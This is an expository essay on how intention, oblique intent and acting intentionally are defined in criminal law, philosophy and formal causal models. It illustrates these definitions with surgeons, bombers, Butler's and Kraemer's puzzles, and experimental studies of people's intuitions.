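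A narrower restriction, which doesn't depend on imagination or certainty, is that separate variables in a causal model have to be things one could set separately. Pruss describes a magnate who will give billions to famine relief if someone enters his zoo at night and kills the first mammal he sees. The first mammal turns out to be the zookeeper. The shooter knows this, kills him anyway, and says he intended only to kill a mammal. There is only one death here, since nothing could make the mammal die while the zookeeper lived. The model should therefore have one variable, and the shooter intends the zookeeper's death.

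Pruss also condemns the shooter, but for a different reason. He thinks the shooter may have intended only the death of a mammal, because the zookeeper's humanity played no part in the shooter's reasons. The shooter still *accomplished* the death of a human being, since it was the same death, and Pruss would judge him by what he accomplished.

The restriction only rules out models that count one event twice. It doesn't defeat the cavers' excuse, because an explosion and the death it causes are different events. A man could in principle survive an explosion.

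### The stranger who was his uncle

Even this restriction has to allow for what the agent knows. In an example by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis sets out to kill his uncle and on the way accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Ward and colleagues draw two models of this example. The model of Louis's beliefs has separate variables for the deaths of the uncle and the pedestrian, because Louis thinks they are different people. The model of the facts includes only one death, since they are the same person.

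To test what Louis would intend, suppose that he keeps control of the car and can choose whether to brake, and that his uncle's death is worth 100 to him and a stranger's death −100. In his own model, the pedestrian is a stranger, so hitting him is worth −100 and braking is worth 0. Louis would therefore brake, and if he didn't, the definition would not count the collision as intended. In the factual model, the pedestrian is his uncle, so hitting him is worth 100. Braking would be worth as much only if the uncle were going to die anyway, so the definition would imply that Louis drives on in order to kill him.

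Louis doesn't have to be certain that the pedestrian is a stranger. If he thinks there is a 1% chance that the man is his uncle, hitting him is worth 1 − 99 = −98. With these numbers, he would want to drive on only if he thought the chance was greater than one half.

A modeller therefore cannot rule out convenient descriptions just by insisting on the variables that fit the facts, because Louis would then count as intending a killing he did not know he was committing. The zookeeper's killer cannot plead ignorance, since he knew whom he was shooting.

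## Bad results that were foreseen as risks

The surgeon operated on her patient believing that he had a 30% chance of dying if she did. She did not intend his death, but she had foreseen the risk. Criminal law has a graded set of terms for people who cause harm that they foresaw or should have foreseen.

### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

In *Homicide Offences* (2026), the Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law of England and Wales, ranks guilty states of mind from intention through recklessness down to negligence. The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute for American states, has four levels instead of three. (Twenty-five states have provisions on fault that it influenced, according to England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*.) Under the Code, a person causes a result

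- *purposely* if it is her "conscious object" to cause it;
- *knowingly* if she is aware that her conduct is "practically certain" to cause it;
- *recklessly* if she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of it, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave in her situation;
- *negligently* if she should be aware of such a risk, and her failure to notice it departs grossly from reasonable care.

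The surgeon did not cause the death purposely, nor did she cause it knowingly, since a probability of 30% is far from practical certainty. She was not negligent, because she noticed the risk. She was not reckless either. She consciously took a substantial risk, but it was justifiable because operating cut her patient's chance of dying from 70% to 30%. The Code names only kinds of fault, so it has no term for what she did. A surgeon who consciously took the same 30% risk to win a bet about how fast he can operate would be reckless.

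Much therefore depends on the word "unjustifiable", which is easy to leave out. The Law Commission's *Murder, Manslaughter and Infanticide* (2006) describes reckless manslaughter as killing by conduct that the killer knew involved a risk of death or serious harm. Taken alone, that description covers every surgeon who loses a patient in a risky operation, and only the background rule that the killing must be unlawful excludes them. The New Law Journal reports that under the Commission's 2026 proposals, the test would include whether the person "unreasonably ran that risk". The Commission expects to publish its final report in 2028 (*Law of homicide*, 2026).

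### How sure is sure enough

Murder in English law requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury. Someone who had neither purpose can still be guilty if he was sure enough that death or serious injury would follow. Lawyers call this oblique intent, a term from Jeremy Bentham. As Duff quotes him, Bentham required only that the consequence "appeared likely to ensue", so his definition would cover many deaths in desperate operations.

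The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, took from 1960 to 1998 to settle on a stricter standard. In 1960 it was enough that a reasonable person would have foreseen death or serious injury as a likely result. Since Parliament changed the law in 1967, only what the accused actually foresaw has counted. In 1974 the court upheld the murder conviction of a woman who had burned down her romantic rival's house and killed the rival's children. The three judges in the majority each gave a different threshold: a high probability, a probability, and a serious risk.

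The House of Lords settled on virtual certainty as the test for intention in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jurors that they could find intention if Woollin had realised there was "a substantial risk" of it, and they convicted him of murder. The House of Lords reduced the conviction to manslaughter because the judge's phrase blurred the line between intention and recklessness. Under its test, jurors may find intention only if they are sure that death or serious injury was "a virtual certainty (barring some unforeseen intervention)" and that the defendant knew it.

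Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment, took the effect of the direction to jurors to be that a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result. The direction's actual wording is weaker, since jurors may not find intention without virtual certainty, but they don't have to find it when the result was virtually certain. The Model Penal Code classifies the same state of mind differently because it defines "intentionally" to mean only "purposely". Under English law, someone who blows up an aircraft full of people for the insurance money can therefore count as intending the deaths, but under the Code he causes them knowingly.

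### The bomb that probably won't explode

The virtual certainty test gives an odd result when a plan is unlikely to work. In one version of Ashton's aircraft example, the owner's bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, but everyone on board will die if it does. Their deaths are far from virtually certain, so on a literal reading of *Woollin* the owner does not intend them. Yet how reliable his bomb is has nothing to do with his attitude to the passengers.

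A definition the Law Commission drafted in 1993 avoids this. Under it, a person also intends a side effect if he knows it would normally follow if his plan succeeded. Duff likewise holds that a bomber kills intentionally when she is sure that the bomb will kill if it explodes as she intends.

Ashton combines the two approaches and adds them to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Suppose an agent intends to bring about Y = y by doing act a. The agent then obliquely intends a side effect X = x, with a confidence threshold C between 0 and 1, if X is not one of the intended variables and either

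- (a) Pr(X = x under a) > C, or
- (b) Pr(X = x and Y = y under a) / Pr(Y = y under a) > C.

The probabilities are the agent's own estimates. Clause (a) concerns how likely the side effect is overall, and clause (b) concerns how likely it is if the plan succeeds.

In Ashton's example, the insurance payout is worth 100 to the owner, a day's shopping instead is worth 1, and the deaths are worth some negative number k. Planting the unreliable bomb is worth 1.5 + 0.015k, so he prefers it to shopping only if k is above about −33, which makes him fairly callous. He intends to collect the payout. The overall probability of the deaths is 0.015, so clause (a) fails at any sensible threshold. But the insurer pays only if the plane explodes, and then everyone dies, so the probability in clause (b) is 0.015 / 0.015 = 1, and he obliquely intends the deaths however high C is.

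Neither clause of the definition mentions what the agent wants. Ashton thinks this will make oblique intent easier to establish than direct intent, especially for an algorithm whose predictions a court can inspect. Because the definition leaves out what the agent wants, it also covers trivial side effects. Ashton notes that the owner obliquely intends not to go shopping, and calls this slightly strange. The surgeon likewise obliquely intends to use up a box of gloves.

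Duff explains why it can sound wrong to call a foreseen side effect intentional. If someone crosses a snowy lawn knowing that he will leave footprints, it is odd to say that he marked the snow intentionally, unless there was some reason not to mark it. Duff argues that people bring about a foreseen side effect intentionally only if it gave them a reason against acting, because only then do they have anything to answer for. This condition would make no difference in court, since nobody is prosecuted for side effects like a surgeon's use of gloves.

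A fixed threshold causes more trouble when an agent repeats an act. Ashton notes, in discussing recklessness, that even a tiny chance of harm adds up when a machine takes it many times. If a surgeon performs 300 operations that each carry a 2% risk of death, the probability that at least one patient dies is 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or 99.8%. No single death is close to virtually certain, but under clause (a), applied to her whole career, she obliquely intends that somebody die. One therefore has to decide whether to apply the definition to single acts or to policies, and the choice is not obvious for an algorithm that runs the same policy thousands of times.

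### Two operations with a 90% risk

In the running example, the patient's death is not obliquely intended at any threshold above 0.3. A more dangerous operation is a better test. Suppose a patient will certainly die without surgery, and the operation saves 10% of such patients and kills the rest. Operating is worth 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9 to the surgeon, so she operates. Suppose the threshold C is 0.85, which is lower than a court would accept. The 90% risk of death then exceeds C.

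The overall probability of death exceeds the threshold, but the surgeon does not obliquely intend the patient's death. She intends to affect whether he lives, and his death is a value of that same variable. Ashton's condition that the side effect must not involve an intended variable therefore excludes it. The condition would also exclude it if the risk were 98% and the threshold 95%.

Suppose instead that the patient is in no danger, and the surgeon operates only to relieve his pain, with the same 90% risk of killing him. She intends that he live without pain. (The intention has to be described this way because death ends pain too.) Whether he dies is a separate variable, so the exclusion does not apply, and by clause (a) she obliquely intends his death. This seems right, because she would choose to operate only if she valued his life less than a ninth as much as the relief.

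The three rules give different results for these cases. In the table, "yes" means the death can count as intended. Virtual certainty is set at 85%.

| Case | Chance of death | Chance of death if the plan succeeds | *Woollin* | 1993 draft | Ashton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable bomb | 100% | 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unreliable bomb | 1.5% | 100% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Operation to save life | 90% | 0% | Yes | No | No |
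| Operation to relieve pain | 90% | 0% | Yes | No | Yes |

The *Woollin* wording fails on the unreliable bomb and on the operation to save life. The 1993 draft handles both correctly, but it excuses the surgeon who risks killing a man to relieve his pain, because he is alive whenever her plan succeeds. Only Ashton's definition gives the natural answer in all four cases.

### Results that the agent acts to avoid

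Ashton's exclusion resembles a proviso that the legal scholar J. C. Smith proposed in 1990. Under that proviso, as Ashton reports it, a person does not obliquely intend a result if his purpose is to avoid it. Smith's example is a father in a burning house who throws his child out of the window. He knows that the fall will seriously injure the child, but that the fire will kill the child if he does nothing. Without such a proviso, he would count as intending serious injury, and if the child died of it, he would have the state of mind for murder. The Law Commission's *A New Homicide Act for England and Wales?* (2005) also discusses a proviso to the definition of "intentionally" that is meant to prevent counter-intuitive findings.

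Excluding a variable is a poor substitute for Smith's proviso, though, because it excuses some people it shouldn't. Suppose an archer bets that he can shoot an apple off a child's head, knowing he has a 3% chance of hitting the apple and a 97% chance of hitting the child. If the variable is what the arrow hits, he intends the arrow to hit the apple. Hitting the child is another value of the same variable, so he does not obliquely intend it, however certain it is.

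Even with the exclusion, the surgeon can also count as obliquely intending the patient's death. Suppose the modeller adds a variable for whether the patient dies on the operating table rather than of cancer. The surgeon does not intend to affect that variable, and the patient has a 90% chance of dying on the table, so she obliquely intends that he die there. The verdict depends on the choice of variables, as it does in the closeness problem.

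The surgeon and the archer differ in what would happen if they did nothing. Without the operation, the patient is certain to die. Without the arrow, the child is safe. One could express Smith's proviso by dropping the exclusion and adding a condition to Ashton's definition: some alternative act must have been less likely to lead to the result. The archer and the bomber had such an alternative, as did the surgeon who operated only to relieve pain. The surgeon who operated to save a life did not. (The result has to be death, however it comes about. Otherwise "death on the operating table" causes the same trouble as before.)

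The burning house case is harder. If the model has separate variables for whether the child lives and whether the fall injures him, the father could have avoided the injury by leaving him in the fire, so the new condition does not rule out oblique intention. If the model has one variable with the values unharmed, injured and dead, injury is the best result that throwing the child can achieve, so by the best-possible-outcome rule the father intends it *directly*. One possible solution is to follow the *Woollin* direction and treat "death or serious bodily harm" as a single result. The child would suffer one or the other whatever the father did, so no alternative was less likely to lead to that result, and the father does not obliquely intend it.

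### The 2% operation

Comparing an act with safer alternatives is useful for ruling out oblique intent, but Ashton also uses such a comparison to establish direct intent, where it does a lot of damage. Ashton's general definition of direct intent does not rely on utilities or on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's tests. By this definition, an agent directly intends a result by doing an act if

1. the agent could have done something else;
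2. the agent is capable of observing or inferring the result;
3. the agent foresees that the act can cause the result;
4. *either* the agent aims at the result or desires it (explicit aim), *or* the agent could have done something that was, by the agent's own estimate, less likely to cause it (implicit aim).

Suppose a surgeon replaces a painful knee joint. The operation has a 2% risk of killing the patient, who would otherwise face no such risk. She foresees the risk, would know if he died, and could have declined to operate. Declining was less likely to cause his death, so she meets the implicit-aim condition. Read literally, the definition implies that she directly intends to kill him, although the law would not even call her reckless.

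On this account, the surgeon in the running example does not directly intend her patient's death, but only because the patient is more likely to die if she does nothing. If a colleague could perform the same operation with a 29% risk of death, she would have a safer alternative, and she would count as directly intending the death if she operated herself.

The literal reading would also turn almost every case of oblique intent into one of direct intent. The aircraft owner could have made the passengers' deaths less likely by going shopping, so he would intend them directly. Ashton presents those deaths as a standard example of oblique intent, and treats the pain of a visit to the dentist the same way, so the clause cannot be meant literally.

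Ashton defends the clause as a description of what courts do. If someone points a gun he knows is loaded at another person's head and fires, a court will conclude that he aimed to do harm, whatever he says. Ashton concedes that an autonomous vehicle that only tried to make bad outcomes less likely might never leave the garage.

This defence suggests a narrower reading, on which the implicit-aim clause concerns evidence and applies only when nobody knows what the agent was aiming at. The knee surgeon's aim is known, so her choice to operate would not show that she wanted anything else. But the clause would then have no effect whenever the agent's utilities are available, as they are in all the causal definitions.

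Another way to narrow it is to count only alternatives that would have served the agent's other aims equally well. Declining to operate would leave the patient with a painful knee, so it no longer counts against the surgeon. But if she knows of a second method that works as well, takes no more effort and carries no risk of death, choosing the dangerous one is at least suspicious. The man with the gun is in a similar position, because he could have fired at the ceiling if he only wanted to make a noise. The aircraft owner would directly intend the deaths only if he could just as easily have blown up the plane while it was empty in its hangar. Otherwise they would fall under oblique intent, where Ashton puts them.

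This reading avoids the absurd conclusion about the knee operation, but it is still slightly too broad. A surgeon who doesn't much care which patients survive might use the dangerous method out of habit. That is reckless, perhaps worse, but she isn't trying to kill anyone. Her choice would be better evidence that she meant to kill if the dangerous method also took more effort, since she would then be working harder for a method whose only distinctive effect was a risk of death.

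### Foreseen and still permitted

The doctrine of double effect can excuse the surgeon even though she foresaw the death. In its traditional form, it permits an act with a bad effect on four conditions: the act is not wrong in itself, the agent does not intend the bad effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

The surgeon in the running example meets all four conditions, since the operation improves her patient's chances and his death is neither her aim nor her means. The surgeon who runs a 90% risk of the patient's death to relieve pain meets the first three but not the fourth. Causal definitions of intention can help with the second and third conditions, but they don't settle the fourth. That condition serves much the same purpose as "unjustifiable" in the Model Penal Code.

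Double effect helps less with the wound. Opening the patient's chest is a serious injury that the surgeon is certain to cause. Ashton points out that one could regard such harm as either directly intended (as a means to the cure) or obliquely intended, and that the surgeon is not culpable either way. This matters in English law because an intention to cause really serious injury satisfies the mental element of murder. If the patient dies of the wound, the surgeon arguably had the intention required for murder, even though she was trying to save him. Under the Law Commission's proposals, killing with that intention would become second-degree murder, so splitting murder into degrees would not remove the difficulty.

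She has not killed *unlawfully*, because her patient agreed to the operation and she performed it properly for a medical purpose. The father in the burning house cannot rely on consent, but he might appeal to necessity, which Ashton describes as another excuse outside any theory of intent.

Duff argues for keeping these excuses separate from intention, because to say that someone brought about a harm intentionally is to say that she must answer for it, and she may have a good answer. Sometimes a person can deny that she has anything to answer for. Duff discusses a doctor who prescribes contraceptives to a fifteen-year-old girl, knowing that this will make it easier for someone to commit the offence of having sex with her. The doctor might argue that her job is to look after her patient's health, and that the offence is not her concern. The surgeon cannot make that argument about the wound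 or the risk of death, because her job requires her to consider her patient's survival, so she has to justify the operation.

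## When success is unlikely: intending, hoping and acting intentionally

In the running example, the operation will probably succeed. When success is unlikely, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer "hopes" to "intends", as with the doctor who sees a 30% chance of complete remission. They find it strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the $5,000,000 top prize. But Definition 4.8, which requires only that a result be possible, implies that the ticket buyer and the doctor intend the best results they could get.

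Criminal law is consistent with the definition. Ashton takes the example of a long-range assassin from Alexander and Kessler's *Mens Rea and Inchoate Crimes* (1997). The assassin knows that he will probably miss, but if he hits his victim, he meant to. In *R v Mohan* (1976), an English judge described direct intent as a decision to bring about the offence "insofar as it lies within the accused's power". Someone can make that decision while knowing that the outcome depends mostly on things outside his power.

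The odds cannot explain why "intends" sounds right for the assassin but not for the doctor, because the assassin's odds may be much worse than 30%. What each person does to bring about the result seems to matter more. The assassin chooses his position, allows for the wind and may fire again if he misses, whereas the ticket buyer can only wait. By this standard the doctor is like the assassin, since she adjusts what she does to the patient's condition throughout the operation. She can both intend and hope to cure him. "Intends" may sound wrong only because telling the patient "I intend to cure you" would mislead him about his chances.

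### Whether intending requires expecting to succeed

The philosopher H. P. Grice imagined a man who says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may be in prison by then. His listener would object that he should have said he intended to go if he was free. Grice thought the man's first statement was more than misleading, and concluded that people can intend only what they believe they will do. David Velleman goes further and treats an intention as a kind of belief about what one will do. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque built a similar condition into their 1990 logic of intention for artificial agents. In that logic, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe it, an agent intends a goal only if he has a plan that he believes will achieve it. On all these views, the doctor intends to operate, and perhaps to try to cure her patient, but she does not intend to cure him.

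Donald Davidson disagreed with Grice, using an example quoted in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'* (Quillien and German, 2021). In it, he presses hard on his pen to make ten legible carbon copies, without being confident that he is succeeding. If he is in fact making ten copies, he is certainly doing so intentionally. Davidson argued that *saying* "I intend to" leads a listener to expect success, but that someone can have an intention without being entitled to announce it in those words.

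Michael Bratman also allows people to intend what they doubt they will achieve, but he thinks a rational person's intentions must be jointly achievable as far as she knows. He describes someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that she can hit either target but not both, and she knows this. She hits the first target, surely intentionally, but she was trying just as hard to hit the second. If trying meant intending, she would have intended two things she knew could not both happen. Bratman concludes that she intended neither, and that people can do something intentionally without having intended to do it.

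Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions lead to a different answer. Suppose the player has a 30% chance of hitting each target, gains 100 from hitting either, and loses 1 by playing. Her expected utility from playing is 59. Her expected utility from not playing would be 30 with the result for one target held fixed and 60 with both held fixed, so she intends to affect both results. She would rather hit each target than miss it, so by Definition 4.8 she intends to hit the first and intends to hit the second, but she does not intend to hit both, because she knows that is impossible. Their definitions therefore describe aiming at a result, which is weaker than what Bratman calls intending. Aiming is enough to convict the assassin, and it is also what most people mean when they say that the surgeon was trying to save her patient.

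### Butler's problem

A person can aim at a result and get it without having brought it about intentionally. When Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe described a darts novice who hits a triple 20 on the first try, people tended to deny that the novice did it intentionally. Malle and Knobe also asked undergraduates what it means to do something intentionally. As Quillien and German recount, the students' answers included skill as well as desire, belief, intention and awareness of what one is doing. The philosophers Alfred Mele and Paul Moser argued in 1994 that intentional action requires skill, and others have proposed that it requires control.

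These requirements look doubtful in light of a problem that Ronald Butler posed to readers of the philosophy journal *Analysis* in 1977. Brown hopes to throw a six in an ordinary dice game, and does. We do not say that he threw the six intentionally. Another time, Brown puts one cartridge into a six-chambered revolver, spins the chamber, aims at Smith and pulls the trigger, hoping to kill him. If Smith dies, we say that Brown killed him intentionally. But the chance of success was one in six both times, and Brown had no more control over the chamber than over the die.

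Nadelhoffer (2004) reviews the replies in *The Butler problem revisited*. Many readers thought that the difference was moral, since one act is murder and the other is part of a game. Butler called this nonsense, because Brown could have shot a bottle intentionally in the same way. E. J. Lowe agreed that morality explains why people judge the cases differently, but argued that they are wrong to say Brown killed Smith intentionally, because the two cases are parallel. Mele and Steven Sverdlik objected that Butler should have compared killing Smith with winning the game, since both are Brown's ends, whereas rolling a six is his means of winning.

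Nadelhoffer tested these replies on undergraduates, with 40 answering each question. He added a game in which Brown shoots at a paper target with one bullet in the revolver, and a case in which Brown can set off a bomb in Smith's building only by rolling a six. The chance of success is one in six in every case.

| Case | Did Brown intentionally ... | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Dice game | roll a six? | 10% |
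| Dice game | win the game? | 62.5% |
| Revolver and paper target | hit the bull's-eye? | 75% |
| Die that sets off a bomb | roll a six? | 55% |
| Die that sets off a bomb | kill Smith? | 87.5% |
| Revolver and Smith | kill Smith? | 92.5% |

Each reply is partly right. Most students thought that Brown hit the paper target intentionally, as Butler would have expected, and asking about winning instead of rolling a six removes most of the contrast that puzzled him. But morality also matters, since the proportion who said that Brown rolled the six intentionally rose from 10% to 55% when the six killed someone, although he had no skill or control in either case. This is a serious problem for the view that the ordinary idea of acting intentionally always requires skill.

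Mele suggested that people mistakenly assume that anyone to blame for a result must have brought it about intentionally, and that they would drop this assumption if reminded of negligence and recklessness. Nadelhoffer gave another 40 students such a reminder, a story about a drunk driver who kills a family of five. The students blamed the driver heavily (5.1 on a scale from 0 to 6), but 92% said that he had not killed the family intentionally. They then read the bomb story, and 47.5% still said that Brown had rolled the six intentionally. This was only three fewer students than in the earlier group, so Mele's explanation probably isn't the main one.

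### Kraemer's puzzle

In the dice game, Brown wins if and only if he rolls a six. The two results are therefore equally likely, yet many more people say that he won intentionally than that he rolled the six intentionally. This is called Kraemer's puzzle, after E. R. Kraemer. He thought that Brown had more control over winning because he could have opted out of the game, but could not opt out of the number on the die once he had thrown it. Lowe replied that Brown could equally have opted out of throwing the die. Florian Cova and colleagues suggest that "intentionally" is ambiguous, so that "intentionally won" means that Brown wanted to win, while "intentionally rolled a six" means that he controlled the die.

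In *The Know-How Solution to Kraemer's Puzzle*, Pavese and Henne propose instead that Brown knows how to win, namely by rolling a six, but does not know how to roll a six. In one of the stories they used to test this, Jane is on a game show and pushes a button that opens one of ten doors at random. She wants the car behind door three, and door three opens. In another, Joan pulls a lever that shoots an arrow down one of ten paths, hoping to kill Bill, who is on path eight. Participants rated from −50 to 50 how far they agreed that the woman had intentionally achieved her end (winning the car or killing Bill) and her means (opening door three or sending the arrow down path eight).

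| Story | Participants | End | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four harmless stories, including Jane's | 843 | −11 | −28 |
| Someone has rigged the button, and Jane knows | 211 | 43 | 44 |
| Someone has rigged the button, and Jane does not know | 213 | −8 | −20 |
| Joan's arrow takes a random path | 211 | 32 | −23 |
| Someone has rigged the lever, and Joan does not know | 115 | 30 | −29 |
| Someone has rigged the lever, and Joan knows | 113 | 45 | 20 |

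Ratings of know-how followed a similar pattern. In the harmless stories, participants rated know-how at 13 for the end and −28 for the means, and this difference statistically accounted for the whole gap in intentionality. Both gaps disappeared when Jane knew about the rigged button but remained when she did not, even though door three was certain to open. So the actual odds are not enough to make people call the means intentional.

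But the evidence is weaker than it first looks. In another experiment, with 598 participants, telling Jane about the rigging closed the gap in know-how but had no detectable effect on the gap in intentionality. Pavese and Henne think the intentionality gap was too small to begin with. In Joan's story, where it is much larger, know-how accounts for only about half of it, and a gap of 25 points remains even when she knows about the rigging.

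Kieran Setiya describes a harder case for Pavese and Henne's view. Someone trying to defuse a bomb has no idea what the wires do, cuts the red one in desperation, and the timer stops. Setiya thinks that he defused the bomb intentionally without knowing how. Pavese and Henne answer that know-how comes in degrees, and that he at least knew that cutting the right wire would work. But by that standard Fred, in one of Nadelhoffer's later cases, also has some know-how. Fred knows that the right ten-digit code wins $1,000,000 from a lottery machine, types ten digits at random, and happens to get it right. Most people deny that he won intentionally. Pavese and Henne reply that people do not credit anyone with knowing how to win a fair lottery.

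Another of Nadelhoffer's cases, which Quillien describes in *Luck and intentional action*, is a problem for this reply. Someone prevents a nuclear reactor from exploding by guessing a computer's ten-digit password. Participants judged that he prevented the explosion intentionally. His guess was as unlikely to be right as Fred's, and he knew no more than Fred did about which digits to type. The obvious difference between the two cases is what was at stake.

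### Whether the desire caused the result

Quillien and German try to explain all of this with one idea. They propose that someone did X intentionally if her attitude towards X caused X in the usual way, through a decision she made. "Attitude" means how much she wanted X to happen or not to happen. When she wanted X, this means roughly that X happened *because* she wanted it.

The explanation depends on how people judge causes. Lightning and oxygen are both necessary for a forest fire, but people call the lightning the cause. They seem to imagine other ways things could have gone, and to count something as a strong cause if the result usually goes along with it. A strong cause therefore has what Quillien calls necessity (the result would not have happened without it) and robustness (it would still have produced the result if the circumstances had been slightly different). A novice marksman's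 desire to hit the bull's-eye may be necessary for his lucky shot, but it isn't robust, because in most of the alternatives he wants to hit the target and misses.

The proposal also offers an answer to Kraemer's puzzle. If Joan had not wanted to kill Bill, she would not have pulled the lever, and he would have lived. But if she had wanted the arrow to go down path three instead, she would still have pulled the lever, and the arrow might still have gone down path eight. So her desire to kill Bill looks like a stronger cause of his death than her desire for path eight was of the arrow taking that path.

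Six studies by Quillien and German compare ratings of intention with ratings of cause. In the simplest study, 195 people read 19 sentences about a woman called Anne, such as "Anne was sweating" and "Anne watered her new plants". Half rated whether she did these things intentionally, and half rated whether what happened depended on her wanting it. The two groups' average ratings were almost perfectly correlated (0.96).

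Another study, with 201 participants, used a coincidence much like that of Louis and his uncle. Alice is driving to buy a gun to kill Bob and accidentally runs him over without recognising him. On a scale from 1 to 7, people gave 2.76 for "Alice intentionally killed Bob", compared with 6.78 when she recognised him and accelerated. Ratings for whether her desire caused the death were also lower, at 3.48 compared with 6.17, even though the accident would not have happened without that desire, which was why she was driving there.

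A third study examined cases in which success seems unlikely. Earl, an excellent bowler, believes someone has replaced the pins with 200-pound metal ones and that he has almost no chance of knocking them down. The pins are ordinary, and he knocks them all down. In two other stories, a worker presses a button to shut down a reactor although he lacks the necessary key card, and a gunman fires a rifle he thinks is empty. The 66 participants gave an average rating of 2.24 for whether the agent believed he would succeed, but 4.64 for whether he acted intentionally.

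This supports Davidson's view that one can do something intentionally without expecting to succeed. It does not refute Grice, because he was discussing intending rather than acting intentionally, and if Bratman is right, people can do something intentionally without intending it. The gunman is also an odd example. In the story he is convinced that shooting will have no effect, but on Quillien and German's own account, an agent has to give his act at least some chance of success.

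Two further studies make it less likely that "it happened because she wanted it" is just a longer way of saying "she did it intentionally". If it were, the correlations would show very little. In one study, 263 participants judged a case in which office workers have chips in their heads that control the air conditioning. If the chip responds to a worker's wishes without any request, people give 4.64 for whether the room got cooler because he wanted it to, but only 3.15 for whether he made it cooler intentionally. If he has to make a request in his head, the ratings are nearly equal (5.22 and 5.26).

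In the other study, with about 130 participants, two committee members vote on whether to buy a professor new computers. Mr A almost always votes yes and Mr B almost always votes no, but this time both vote yes. When the purchase needs both votes, participants rate Mr B higher for having intentionally given her the computers (5.67 against 5.22). When one vote is enough, they rate Mr A higher (5.39 against 4.83). Ratings of cause reverse in the same way, as Quillien and German's model of causal judgment predicted. Neither know-how nor blame seems to explain this reversal.

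### Luck with skill held constant

Quillien extends the comparison to luck, and asks participants about know-how and about whether the act raised the probability of the result. In the first of three studies, 198 people read about expert and novice marksmen who hit either a bull's-eye or an aunt whose money they hope to inherit. In Knobe's original experiment with the bull's-eye, 79% had said that the expert hit it intentionally and 28% that the novice did. Quillien again found that skill mattered, but much less when the victim was the aunt. Ratings of cause followed the same pattern. (This may not be purely a moral effect, because a person is an easier target than a bull's-eye.)

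Another study of Kraemer's puzzle, with 673 participants, had mixed results. In the story about Joan's arrow, participants gave an average rating of 6.01 out of 7 for whether she killed Bill intentionally, but only 2.62 for whether she intentionally sent the arrow down path eight. Their ratings of cause followed the same pattern (5.39 and 2.68). In a harmless story about winning a car by drawing a green ball, they rated winning as slightly more intentional than drawing the ball (2.70 against 2.20), but their ratings of cause were nearly identical. The causal account therefore does not explain the whole puzzle.

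The remaining study, with 142 participants, tested luck separately from skill and the agent's state of mind. Liz wants a green gumball. Button G dispenses a gumball from a container of mostly green ones, and button P from a container of mostly purple ones, but the machine occasionally mixes up the containers. Liz presses G, either because she knows what the buttons do or at random, and gets a green gumball. Participants' average rating of whether she got it intentionally was 4.65 when the machine worked normally and 3.14 when it had mixed up the containers, which made her success a stroke of luck. The mix-up made more difference when she knew what the buttons did. Ratings of cause also showed this interaction, but ratings of know-how and of raised probability did not.

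In all three studies, ratings of cause predicted ratings of intentionality better than either rival predictor did. Across the twelve conditions, the average ratings of cause and intentionality correlated at 0.98. But ratings of cause accounted for only about half to two thirds of the effects of luck and of the means-end difference, and Quillien acknowledges that the evidence is mostly correlational.

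### How the formal definitions compare

Liz has the same beliefs and desires whether or not the machine mixes up its containers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions of intended outcomes depend only on the agent's state of mind before acting, so they imply that she intended the same thing in both cases. That is plausible, but people's ratings of whether she acted *intentionally* differed by a point and a half between the cases. The definitions therefore cannot serve as an account of acting intentionally.

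Definition 6, from Ward and colleagues, does better here because it depends on what would have happened under an alternative act. Suppose Liz's alternative is to press P. If the machine works normally, P would probably have given her a purple gumball, so pressing G made the difference and she intentionally caused the green one. If the machine mixes up the containers, P would have drawn from the mostly green container and probably given her a green gumball anyway, so she did not intentionally cause it. If she does not know what the buttons do, P is as good as G as far as she knows, so the definition implies that she intended nothing by choosing G. These implications match the direction of all three effects in the study.

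But Definition 6 gives the wrong result when the agent has no second button. If Brown had not thrown the die, there would have been no six, so by this definition he intentionally rolled one. Only 10% of Nadelhoffer's students agreed. The definition also implies that the novice marksman hit the bull's-eye intentionally. In Quillien's terms, it requires necessity but not robustness.

A requirement that the act be reliable enough should not use the agent's own probabilities. Earl thought he would almost certainly fail, yet people were confident that he had knocked the pins down intentionally (6.36 out of 7 in the original experiment by Mele and Fiery Cushman). Conversely, in an experiment that Quillien describes, a girl wrongly believes that most of the gumballs in a machine are tasty and happens to get one of the few tasty ones. Most participants denied that she got it intentionally. Even with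 the true probabilities, a single cutoff would not fit Butler's cases, where people judge the same odds differently depending on what is at stake.

### A successful operation and a failed one

In the simplified model that Quillien and German describe, a cause's strength is its correlation with the result across the alternatives that people imagine. People tend to imagine normal alternatives, including ones in which nobody breaks a moral rule. Suppose, for illustration, that people imagine an abnormal desire, such as Brown's desire to kill, in 10% of the alternatives, and a normal desire, such as his desire to throw a six, in 90%. Suppose also that he shoots or throws only if he has the desire. The correlation between desire and result is then 0.39 for the killing and 0.14 for the six, although the odds of success are the same.

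The surgeon's patient has a 70% chance of living if she operates and 30% if she does not. Her desire that he live is normal, so people imagine it in 90% of the alternatives, and its correlation with his living is 0.25. For an operation that saves 95% of patients who would otherwise die, the correlation is 0.81. The model therefore predicts that, if the patient lives, people will readily say that the second surgeon saved him intentionally but will hesitate to say so of the first.

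The model may underestimate how readily people call an outcome intentional. The man who guessed the reactor's password had a normal desire to prevent the explosion and almost no chance of success, so the model gives a correlation close to zero, yet people judged that he had prevented it intentionally. Quillien concedes that current models have difficulty with this case. If people judge a life saved against the odds in the same way, even the doctor with a 30% chance may count as having cured her patient intentionally.

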